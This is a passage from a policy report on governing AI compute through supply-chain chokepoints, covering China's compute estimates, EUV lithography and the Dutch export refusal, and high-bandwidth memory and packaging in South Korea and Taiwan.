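An excluded state's share of the world's compute can fall even as its own compute grows. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and the total doubles every year, reaching 800 after three years. An excluded state that starts with 10 units and can make 3 more each year at home will then have 19. Its share will have fallen from 10 percent to 2.4 percent, but its own compute will have nearly doubled.

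Illustration: an excluded state that starts with 10 of the world's 100 units

| Units made at home in years 1, 2 and 3 | Stock after three years | Share of the world's 800 units | Change in its own compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 1.3% | None |
| 3, 3, 3 | 19 | 2.4% | 1.9 times as much |
| 3, 6, 12 | 31 | 3.9% | 3.1 times as much |
| 10, 10, 10 | 40 | 5% | 4 times as much |
| 10, 20, 40 | 80 | 10% | 8 times as much |

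If the state produces a constant 3 units a year, it has 10 + 3*t* units after *t* years, while the world has 100 × 2<sup>*t*</sup>. The state's share shrinks towards zero even though its stock keeps growing. To keep its share, it would have to produce 10 units in the first year and double its output every year after that.

Chips also wear out. If the state loses a fifth of its stock each year and still makes 3 units a year, it has about 12 units after three years and levels off at 15, when losses equal new production. Its stock shrinks only if it makes fewer than 2 units a year. Suppliers who want to reduce the state's compute, and not just its share, therefore have to limit what it can produce at home, which requires controlling chipmaking machines as well as finished chips.

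### Relative and absolute compute

A government that wants to deny compute to a rival can be satisfied if the rival's share falls, because its aim is to keep the rival behind. The AI developer Anthropic, for example, argues for tighter controls on compute for Chinese laboratories so that democracies can lock in a lead. In the illustration, such a policy succeeds even though the excluded state nearly doubles its compute.

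A safety limit concerns absolute capability. Suppose training a certain dangerous model takes 15 units. Producing 3 units a year, the excluded state passes that level in its second year, when it has 16 units, even though its share has fallen to 4 percent. Better algorithms also keep lowering the compute such a model needs, so the state might eventually train it without adding any chips.

A relative lead can still help safety indirectly, by giving the leader time. In October 2026, Parrack argued in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has enough of a lead to slow its most advanced AI development, because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. He expects this to become an advantage in speed as well, because as AI improves, a country can use more compute to run more AI researchers and experiments in parallel. He also considers the objection that export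 controls might fail during the slowdown.

This argument works only if the leader slows down. The extra time would then reduce the danger from the leader's own models, but would not prevent a rival from eventually training a dangerous one.

### What controls have done to China's compute

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye (November 2026) estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

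Cottier and Bye counted cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. Their estimate is about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. If their figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger's capacity could be between about 3 and 12 percent of Colossus 2's. H100-equivalents are also a rough measure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts divide a chip's peak speed by that of an H100, and cautions against relying on this calculation alone.

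Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site at 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August 2026, and projects 141,000 for early 2028. Cottier and Bye nevertheless expect it to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

Horinger can give an idea of how large a training run a Chinese company could carry out at one site. Cottier and Bye reviewed other leading Chinese sites and found only two likely to match or slightly exceed it. But Horinger is a poor guide to China's total compute, because by their estimate it had used only 11 percent of the 910C chips sold. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of these chips by the end of March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s.

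Chinese companies have other sources of compute. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel, Sherman and colleagues, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China, compared with 170 megawatts for the chips running at Horinger. Companies also rent compute abroad. The Russian trade site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, puts the rented compute at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027 (*Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, 2026). The American rule of November 2026 on remote access could make the 2027 figure too high.

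Chips, rather than buildings or electricity, seem to be the main constraint on China's AI compute. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, including data centres that do little or no AI work. China thus has over 40 percent of the American capacity but, by Parrack's figure, only about a ninth of the AI compute. However, published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

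The gap in new production is even wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia, and say that export controls limit Huawei's most important ways of catching up. Feith, of the Hudson Institute, cites a larger gap from the Institute for Progress, which estimates that American production in 2026 will equal 6.89 million of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, compared with between 62,000 and 160,000 from Huawei. If production stays this unequal, China's share of the combined stock will keep falling.

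A projection by the Council on Foreign Relations closely resembles the illustration. The Council assumes, generously, that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and 4 million in 2027. Even so, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from about 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent. Chinese output could grow faster, however, as domestic factories learn to make high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, although it also expects Nvidia to get more compute from each gigabyte.

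These estimates support the view that controls have kept China behind, but they do not show how much of the gap the controls caused, since American companies might have built more anyway. They also suggest that the controls have not kept China's computing power low enough to serve as a safety limit. Horinger's capacity is within the range that Barnett thinks a leading model may need. At half its theoretical speed, the site would need about three days to perform as many operations as GPT-4's training took. It has roughly 5,000 times the computing power that the proposed superintelligence treaty would allow in an unmonitored cluster.

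## EUV lithography and its suppliers

EUV lithography machines are the hardest to replace of the chipmaking machines that suppliers would have to control. ASML shipped 48 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. One machine costs between $150 million and $400 million and has more than 100,000 parts, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026).

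### How an EUV machine prints a pattern

The shorter the wavelength of light, the finer the pattern it can print. EUV light occurs naturally in outer space, but a chip factory has to make its own. The first two steps below explain how the machine does this, based on ASML's *Light and lasers*.

1. A generator shoots droplets of molten tin, about 25 micrometres across, into a vacuum chamber at 70 metres a second.
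2. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake. A stronger pulse turns the tin into plasma, an extremely hot, electrically charged gas that gives off EUV light. The machine repeats this 50,000 times a second.
3. A curved mirror called the collector gathers the light, and further mirrors shape it into an even beam.
4. The beam strikes the mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. In an EUV machine the mask is also a mirror, with dark areas that absorb the light.
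5. More mirrors shrink the reflected pattern and focus it onto the wafer. The wafer's light-sensitive coating, called resist, changes wherever the light lands.
6. The machine shifts the wafer and prints the same pattern for the next chip, until it has covered the whole disc.

Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a near-vacuum, and engineers steer it with mirrors instead of lenses. A single surface would reflect very little of it. As van Gerven explains in the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips, mirror makers therefore stack alternating layers of molybdenum and another material, each a few nanometres thick, so that the faint reflections reinforce one another.

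Even these mirrors reflect only about 70 percent of the light, so about 3 percent (0.7<sup>10</sup>) is left after ten of them. If each reflected 65 percent instead, only 1.3 percent of the light would reach the wafer, and every exposure would take about twice as long. The mirrors also have to be very smooth. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* says that if one were the size of Germany, its tallest "mountain" would be one millimetre high.

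### Resolution and repeated patterning

A standard formula, the Rayleigh criterion, gives the smallest feature a lithography machine can print in one exposure:

smallest feature = k<sub>1</sub> × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k<sub>1</sub> depends on the manufacturing process, and ASML gives 0.25 as the factor's lower physical limit. Factories usually work somewhat above that, so the table also shows the result for 0.30.

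| Method | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Smallest feature at k<sub>1</sub> = 0.25 | At k<sub>1</sub> = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | 42.9 nm |
| Standard EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10.2 nm | 12.3 nm |
| High-aperture EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6.1 nm | 7.4 nm |

Immersion machines have the largest numerical aperture because the water between lens and wafer raises it above 1, which is impossible in air. But their light has a wavelength 14 times longer than that of EUV, so standard EUV machines still print features about three and a half times finer.

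The formula limits a single exposure, so a factory can print finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times. When lines are too close together for an immersion machine to print at once, engineers divide them between two masks. They print and etch every second line, then coat the wafer again and print the remaining lines in the gaps. With three or four masks, they can place the lines even closer together.

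A "7-nanometre" chip (the name refers to a generation and no longer matches any measurement on the chip) goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to the American Enterprise Institute. On immersion machines, the dozen or so most critical layers each need two to four exposures. The institute estimates that Chinese factories use one and a half to two times as many hours of immersion lithography per wafer as TSMC, which prints those layers with EUV.

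Repeated patterning also lowers the yield, the share of chips that work, because each added exposure is another chance to misalign the pattern or introduce a defect. If a factory exposed 12 layers three times each instead of once, and each of the 24 added exposures spoiled 2 percent of the chips, together they would spoil 38 percent. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that the 5-nanometre process of Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading foundry, costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent and that its yield may be as low as 20 percent.

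Without EUV, China can still make advanced AI chips, but fewer and at a higher cost. In 2023 CSIS thought it would be extremely difficult to use only older machines to make advanced chips at a competitive quantity, quality and price. SMIC had already sold 7-nanometre chips by then, and its main customer, Huawei, has been willing to pay more for them. The American Enterprise Institute, which wants tighter controls on immersion machines, estimates China's production at 1 to 2 percent of the capacity of the American-led supply chain.

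### Who supplies the machine and the factory

ASML assembles EUV machines in the Netherlands, but many of the parts have only one source. Zeiss SMT, in Germany, is its sole supplier of mirrors and other optics. ASML says in its *Strategic report* that Zeiss's capacity limits how many machines ASML can build, and that ASML could hardly stay in business if Zeiss stopped production for long. The German company Trumpf makes the laser that hits the tin droplets, a 30-kilowatt system according to World of Photonics. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, supplies and services the light source, according to PolicyRisk's *ASML Holding*.

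Japanese companies supply much of what a factory needs to use an EUV machine. JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu Chemical make EUV resist, Tokyo Electron makes the equipment that applies and develops it, and Lasertec makes machines that check EUV masks for defects. According to CSIS, Japan also dominates the electron-beam tools used to produce masks and excels in ultra-pure chemicals.

| Supplier | What it supplies | Government that could stop the shipment | What would happen |
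|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Complete machines, parts, servicing | Netherlands; US licences also apply | The buyer could not expand EUV production |
| Cymer | Light source | United States | ASML could not finish new machines |
| Zeiss SMT, Trumpf | Mirrors, laser | Germany, for exports outside the EU | ASML could not finish new machines |
| JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu | Resist | Japan | Existing factories would run short once stocks ran out |
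| Tokyo Electron, Lasertec | Coating and mask-inspection machines | Japan | The buyer would struggle to equip new factories |

The Dutch government has the most direct control because ASML needs a Dutch licence to export a finished machine. But if the Netherlands wanted to sell to a buyer the United States opposed, American officials could refuse to let Cymer's light sources leave California. ASML also says it needs licences under US law for its EUV systems.

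Germany has cruder control. It could refuse to license Zeiss mirrors for export to China, but it would find it harder to keep them from ASML, since goods moving between EU countries normally need no export licence. Even if Germany cut off ASML's supply, it would delay machines for all of ASML's customers and could not target a single customer without Dutch help.

Japanese suppliers sell directly to chip factories, so Japan can block supplies to particular buyers. It did something similar in July 2019, during a political dispute, when it began to require individual licences for exports of EUV resist and two other materials to South Korea, also a US ally.

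Either the Dutch or the American government can block the sale of an EUV machine, which is enough for a policy of denial. A safety condition also requires the group to supply the states that meet it. Neither government can guarantee a sale on its own, so the Netherlands, the United States, Germany and Japan would all have to accept the same terms.

### The Dutch refusal to license EUV for China

The Dutch government at first approved an EUV sale to China, giving ASML a licence in 2018 to ship a $150 million machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (Alper, Sterling and Nellis, 2020) describes how American officials tried to stop the sale.

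US officials first looked for a way to block the sale of the EUV machine to China themselves. US rules covered many foreign-made goods bound for China if American components made up more than 25 percent of their value, but a Commerce Department audit reportedly found that the machine fell below that threshold. The officials then turned to the Dutch government and held at least four rounds of talks with it. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale in June 2019. The Dutch export licence expired unused on 30 June, and on 18 July, when Rutte visited the White House, US officials gave him a classified intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The Netherlands did not renew the licence.

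The Dutch Foreign Ministry said only that the government had sovereign discretion over export licences. The American ambassador was more open, telling a newspaper, "We have made it very clear to the Dutch," according to DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020).

The Netherlands could refuse the sale without a new law because the Wassenaar Arrangement already listed EUV machines. As CSIS explains, the list covers lithography machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres or can print features of 45 nanometres or less. Immersion machines use light of exactly 193 nanometres. The list's formula for feature size ignores repeated patterning and sets k<sub>1</sub> at 0.35, which gives an immersion machine a result of 50 nanometres. Immersion machines therefore fell outside the list, and restricting them required further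 national rules, which followed a 2023 understanding between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan.

In 2023 the United States began to require licences for some shipments of ASML's least advanced immersion machine, which Dutch rules did not restrict. It did this by dropping the exemption for goods with less than 25 percent American content, Bits&Chips (2023) reported. But it exempted the Netherlands from a later expansion of the foreign direct product rule because it expected the Dutch to adopt similar controls, according to Bits&Chips' *ASM, ASML and Nexperia not impacted by new US semicon export crackdown*.

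ASML says it has never shipped an EUV machine to China, or any part specially designed for one. It repeated this in June 2026, after Bloomberg reported that the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, feared a machine had reached China (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). An EUV machine would be hard to smuggle, since the most advanced ones are about the size of a school bus and weigh 180 tons.

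### EUV on the five-part test

EUV is a strong chokepoint in most respects. Only ASML makes the machines, and the Dutch government can legally stop every sale. Refusing to sell them to China takes no existing business from ASML, which has never delivered an EUV machine there, and its EUV sales to other customers grew in 2025. Refusing to sell immersion machines to China would take existing business. Chinese customers, who buy only older types of machine, accounted for 29.1 percent of ASML's sales in 2025, or about €9.5 billion.

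A buyer refused EUV machines would need many years to develop a replacement. China has a prototype in Shenzhen that produces EUV light, but it had not made working chips when Reuters revealed it in December 2025. StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors* reports that former ASML engineers built it and that the project used parts from older ASML machines. The government's target for working chips is 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*. In October 2026 the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt light source, which may take three to five years to commercialise (Tom's Hardware, *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*). Commercial machines use light sources of more than 250 watts (IEEE, *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*).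 Experts doubt that China can build a viable machine within a decade (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

Immersion lithography is the nearer substitute, and ASML competes in it with Nikon of Japan and now with Chinese manufacturers. According to Li (2026), *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, Chinese manufacturers began producing their own immersion machines in July 2026, moving beyond prototypes towards limited commercial use. Factories may still take years to rely on them. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo in October that he had yet to hear of mass production with a similar Chinese machine announced several years ago.

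EUV's main weakness as a chokepoint is that cutting off supply takes effect slowly. A buyer who cannot get a new machine loses no compute at first, because engineers would have needed months to install and adjust the machine, and a wafer can then take up to six months to become finished chips. Machines already in factories keep running. ASML says that about 95 percent of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, and it plans to support one model from the early 1990s until at least 2035.

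### Parts and servicing

Governments could act faster by withholding maintenance. According to the American Enterprise Institute, immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides at the customer's factory. In an EUV machine, tin debris gradually dirties the collector mirror despite a protective flow of gas. Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* says the collector typically lasts well over a year before engineers must replace it. Without replacements, an EUV factory's output would start to fall after about that long, and a shortage of resist could stop production sooner.

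American officials have wanted to use this form of pressure for several years. In April 2024 the Biden administration was reportedly urging the Dutch government to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines in China that they had sold before Dutch controls took effect (Fortune, *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines*, 2024). US rules already limit the help that American citizens and residents can give to advanced Chinese factories. In *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a US House committee has proposed controls on components and consumables as well. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would end all servicing of advanced machines in China.

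IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that more than 300 DUV machines probably run in Chinese factories. Critics of the bill warn that Chinese chipmakers might respond to a service ban by dismantling, modifying and copying the machines. ASML earns an estimated $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year from servicing in China, but up to $9 billion in total sales there could be at risk.

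The effect of a service ban is uncertain. To keep ASML's 1990s machines running, its engineers have had to redesign obsolete electronics and recover knowledge lost when colleagues retired, which suggests that outsiders would find maintenance hard. But Chinese engineers could take parts from some machines to repair others, and a ban would give Chinese toolmakers a guaranteed market for spare parts. A ban would also weaken later threats to withdraw service, because factories that have learned to manage without ASML have less reason to fear losing it again.

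A Dutch ban on servicing EUV machines could put more immediate pressure on Taiwan, South Korea and the United States than on China. China has no ASML EUV machines to maintain, and the factories that depend on them belong to companies such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel. This leverage could matter for O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*, which would need some way to hold the United States to common rules.

### What EUV could do for AI governance

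A suppliers group that controlled EUV machines would have influence over almost every future factory for leading AI chips. It would have few sales to monitor, since ASML ships about 50 machines a year, and ASML's engineers know where the machines are. The group would allow sales only to states that agreed to safety rules. Other states would have to rely on immersion lithography, which has lower yields and higher costs.

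An EUV machine prints whatever pattern is on the mask, so factories use the same machines for phone processors, memory and AI chips. Nobody can tell from a finished AI chip whether its buyer will use it to study proteins or to train a dangerous model. Whoever licenses an EUV machine must therefore guess what a factory will produce, and who will buy it, over decades.

Small errors in that guess could have serious consequences, because officials could not sell a state even one machine for harmless uses and be confident that it would stay short of compute. Suppose an AI processor needs 20 EUV exposures and each wafer yields 30 good processors. ASML's current standard machine can expose 220 wafers an hour, so running a little under 80 percent of the time, it would make about 1.5 million exposures a year. That is enough for 75,000 finished wafers and more than 2 million processors, if the rest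 of the factory kept up. Horinger, by comparison, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, each built around one such processor.

A suppliers group could gain some control over how chips are used by supplying machines, parts and servicing only to chipmakers that register every AI chip and refuse buyers who have not met the safety standard. The chipmakers would then apply the condition to each customer, much as Belfield's registry and the inspections in Scher and colleagues' treaty would require. Because their machines need regular servicing, chipmakers would have a continuing reason to comply. But cutting off parts and servicing for TSMC's EUV machines would also interrupt the supply of processors for phones, computers and cars around the world, including in the member states. Chipmakers might believe the group would do this after a grave violation, but they would have little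 reason to expect it over a few thousand missing chips.

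## Memory, fabrication and packaging in South Korea and Taiwan

Factories use EUV machines to make every kind of chip, but high-bandwidth memory (HBM) goes almost entirely into AI chips and a few other data-centre processors. Suppliers could therefore withhold HBM without stopping phone and car production. South Korean companies make most of the world's HBM, and TSMC, in Taiwan, joins it to the processors.

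### Why memory limits an AI chip

A language model writes one word fragment, or token, at a time. For each fragment, the chip has to use the model's weights, which are far too large to keep inside the processor, so it reads them from memory again and again. Suppose the weights take up 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers 5 terabytes (5,000 gigabytes) a second. Reading all the weights once takes

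100 ÷ 5,000 = 0.02 seconds

The chip can therefore produce at most 50 fragments a second for one stream of text, however fast its processor is.

At that rate the processor is idle nearly all the time. If each weight is one byte, the model has 100 billion weights, and each weight needs about two operations per fragment, a multiplication and an addition. Fifty fragments a second then require 10 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's H200, which has about this much memory bandwidth, can perform roughly 2,000 trillion, so it would run at about 0.5 percent of its maximum speed.

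Data centres make better use of the processor by serving many users each time the chip reads the weights. But the chip must also store a record of each user's text, and an H200 has only 141 gigabytes of memory. If each record takes up 1 gigabyte, about 40 users fill the chip. It then reads 140 gigabytes in each round, which takes 28 milliseconds. Together the users get about 1,430 fragments a second, and the processor still works at only 14 percent of its full speed.

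Many newer models use only some of their weights for each fragment, which eases the problem. Bandwidth also matters less when a developer first trains a model on existing text, because the chip can process many fragments in parallel. A shortage of HBM therefore restricts initial training less than it restricts how many copies of a model a state can run. It also slows reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model writes many answers and learns from those that score well.

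### How manufacturers build HBM

HBM uses the same kind of memory cells as DRAM, a computer's ordinary working memory. Manufacturers make DRAM chips with thousands of copper connections running vertically through the silicon. They grind the chips down to a few tens of micrometres, thinner than a sheet of paper, and stack eight, twelve or sixteen of them on a base chip that handles communication with the processor. One bad joint can ruin a whole stack. If each of twelve layers bonds correctly 99 percent of the time, about 89 percent of the stacks will work.

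A stack's bandwidth is the number of data connections multiplied by the speed of each. The HBM3 standard has 1,024 connections that each carry 6.4 gigabits a second, and there are eight bits in a byte:

1,024 × 6.4 ÷ 8 = 819 gigabytes a second

| Type of memory | Data connections | Speed of each (gigabits a second) | Bandwidth (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DDR5 module | 64 | 6.4 | 51 |
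| HBM3 stack | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 |
| HBM3E stack | 1,024 | 9.6 | 1,229 |
| HBM4 stack | 2,048 | 8 | 2,048 |

An HBM3 stack is 16 times as fast as the ordinary module because it has 16 times as many connections. Six stacks together supply about 5 terabytes a second, the rate assumed in the example above.

### How TSMC joins memory to the processor

Eight HBM4 stacks need more than 16,000 data connections to the processor, far too many for an ordinary circuit board. TSMC's CoWoS process (short for "chip on wafer on substrate") puts the processor and the stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring. The original interposer is a single piece of silicon, while a newer version uses a cheaper material with small silicon bridges embedded only where the chips need dense connections. TSMC then mounts the interposer on a base that connects it to the circuit board. A mistake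 at this stage can waste a finished processor and several expensive memory stacks.

Interposers are large, so few fit on a wafer. Suppose a package with two large processors and eight memory stacks needs an interposer of 2,700 square millimetres. A standard wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, enough for at most 26 interposers, and fewer in practice because rectangles do not completely fill a circle. The same wafer could hold about 60 large processors, enough for 30 packages. TSMC therefore has to process more than one wafer of interposers for every wafer of processors, and the ratio rises as designers add memory.

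TSMC had built its packaging lines for a much smaller market. In September 2023 its chairman, Mark Liu, attributed the shortage of AI chips to a lack of CoWoS packaging capacity rather than of processors. TSMC set out to double that capacity in 2024 and again in 2025, but demand kept growing. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), citing S&P Global, lists advanced packaging, memory and manufacturing capacity among the supplies that have lagged behind demand for AI.

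Packaging companies can also help governments identify AI chips, because they see how large the processor is and whether HBM goes beside it. Under US rules, a foundry could use a fast track for some orders if an approved packaging company handled the chips. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that the American rule of November 2026 sharply narrowed this fast track to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through shell companies in third countries. The change affects Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging companies.

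### Market shares and shortages in 2026

Only two South Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, sell large quantities of advanced HBM. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) gives their shares of HBM revenue, and *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (Evertiq, 2026) gives their shares of all DRAM revenue, including HBM.

| Company | HBM revenue, second quarter of 2026 | All DRAM revenue, third quarter of 2026 |
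|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 50% | 28.7% |
| Samsung | 33% | 37.8% |
| Micron | 18% | 20.6% |

Samsung may have overtaken SK hynix in HBM revenue. The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung earned $8.7 billion from HBM in the third quarter and SK hynix $7.6 billion, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. A year earlier, SK hynix had 64 percent of HBM revenue. Bernstein's figures come from regional export statistics, so the order is uncertain. One reason for the shift is that SK hynix had trouble qualifying its HBM4 with customers. A shift between two South Korean companies matters little to a suppliers group, because the same government can license both. A shift towards Micron would reduce South Korea's influence, though Micron makes much of its HBM in Taiwan and Japan.

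HBM needs about three times as much wafer area as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory, by Micron's estimate, so the AI boom has made all DRAM scarcer. Evertiq reports that the research firm TrendForce expects DRAM contract prices, including HBM, to rise by another 15 to 20 percent in the last quarter of 2026. Hsiao (2026) reports in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* that SK hynix kept 80 percent of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit and has long-term agreements with 14 major customers.

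TSMC's position in fabrication is even stronger. TrendForce credited it with about 71 percent of all foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2025, ten times Samsung's share, and its lead is greater in the most advanced processes. In January 2026 TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year, but a new factory still takes years to build and equip.

### The American control on HBM

In December 2024 BIS began to require licences for HBM going to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Officials needed a definition that would catch HBM whatever a manufacturer called it, so they used memory bandwidth density: bandwidth in gigabytes a second divided by the area of the stack in square millimetres. The control applies above 2. An HBM3 stack covers roughly 110 square millimetres, which gives

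819 ÷ 110 = 7.4

BIS said every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. Ordinary memory falls far below it. To avoid the control, a manufacturer would have to spread an HBM3 stack's bandwidth over more than 400 square millimetres, and several stacks that size would not fit beside a processor. An exception allowed some slower stacks, with a bandwidth density below 3.3, to go to packaging companies under strict conditions.

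The foreign direct product rule extends this control to South Korean products. Samsung and SK hynix use American design software and deposition and etching machines, so they need a US licence to send HBM from South Korea to China. BIS had exempted the Netherlands and Japan from a new rule on chipmaking equipment, but it did not exempt South Korea from the HBM control. The United States could therefore stop the sales without a decision by the South Korean government.

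Chinese companies stockpiled HBM in 2024 as rumours of export controls spread, and they accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year, according to press reports. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had accumulated about 13 million stacks, most of them from Samsung. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so the roughly 907,000 chips Huawei had sold by March 2026 needed more than 7 million.

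The control also excludes HBM already packaged with a processor. Officials treat the package as an AI chip and apply the AI chip rules, which the United States relaxed in January 2026. Each H200 contains six stacks of HBM3E. If China received three million H200s, the number in the Council on Foreign Relations' estimate, it would get 18 million stacks, more than Huawei's stockpile and of a newer generation.

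### China's own HBM

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading DRAM manufacturer, is trying to replace the imports. In late 2025 it was reportedly sending samples of HBM3 to Huawei, more than three years after SK hynix began mass-producing it. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for about 250,000 Ascend 910C chips.

Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next Ascend chips would use HBM of its own design. It promised a version with 4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth by the end of 2026, slightly less than that of Nvidia's H200, which began shipping in 2024. Manufacturing HBM in quantity may be harder than designing it, because yields fall as the stacks get taller, and CXMT cannot buy EUV machines or the best American tools. If Nvidia's advantage in usable memory shrinks as fast as Epoch AI expects, HBM will be a much weaker chokepoint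 within a few years.

### South Korean factories in China

Samsung and SK hynix make no HBM in China, but they have large factories there for other memory. SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, in Dalian. Samsung makes about 40 percent of its flash memory at its factory in Xi'an, according to *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진* (권, 2026). These factories need American equipment, so their future depends on US officials.

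When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it gave the South Korean companies a waiver. It later made them "validated end-users", which let suppliers ship approved equipment to their factories in China without individual licences. In August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) withdrew this status from the three companies that run the factories, with effect from 31 December. BIS expected the change to add about 1,000 licence applications a year (*Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*, 2025). ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China* explains that the factories now need licences even for controlled goods from their own parent companies. *South Korea's Samsung, SK hynix brace for fallout* (Jie, 2025) describes fears that production would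 stop.

A day before their old permission ended, the United States granted Samsung and SK Hynix licences to ship chipmaking tools to China in 2026, according to Reuters' *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. TSMC received a similar licence for its factory in Nanjing, Reuters reported. The annual licences limit how much equipment the companies can bring in, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), and the companies have to renegotiate them each year.

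The Commerce Department said in August 2025 that it would let the factories keep running but did not intend to license upgrades or expansion. Both companies went ahead with upgrades anyway, and *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that they are increasing their spending on equipment in China through 2027. Samsung is moving Xi'an from flash memory with about 200 layers to memory with 286. SK hynix reportedly has permission to make memory with up to 240 layers in Dalian, but it is unclear how much equipment the United States has approved for either factory.

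Samsung and SK hynix have a commercial reason to hurry. The Chinese manufacturer Yangtze Memory Technologies raised its share of China's flash memory market from 28 percent in 2025 to 38.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, while both South Korean companies lost share. If the United States keeps their factories on old technology, Chinese buyers can turn to a domestic supplier over which the United States has much less power.

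SK hynix also tried to trade investment in the United States for permission to expand in China. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to spend about $45 billion on two flash memory factories in New York State, and to fund them partly by increasing production in Dalian. Company executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August, AsiaOne reports, but a senior official, Jeffrey Kessler, still opposed sending more American tools to expand or upgrade production in China. Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) reports that Solidigm dropped the New York plan on 4 December 2026. The lack of equipment licences contributed to the decision, as did a slowdown in the flash memory market.

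The dispute matters for a suppliers group because the United States would need South Korea's cooperation on HBM while restricting the same companies' other business. Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that American policy imposes heavy costs on companies whose help Washington needs, and notes that Chinese state media have urged them to resist. China and Hong Kong also took more than 70 percent of South Korea's memory chip exports in 2022, according to The Diplomat's *The Other Half of 'Chip 4'*, which helps to explain why South Korea hesitated to join an American-led chip grouping that year. The Diplomat adds that South Korea gets more than 75 percent of its raw materials from China, while Taiwan gets less than 10 percent of its own from there.

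### Taiwan's position

Taiwan depends less on Chinese materials than South Korea does, but China claims the island as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States supplies most of Taiwan's imported weapons without formally promising to defend it. Many Taiwanese regard TSMC as a "silicon shield", since an invasion would cut off chips that the United States and China both need. Taiwan therefore has reason to keep the most advanced factories at home, but also to please the American government, which wants more of them in the United States.

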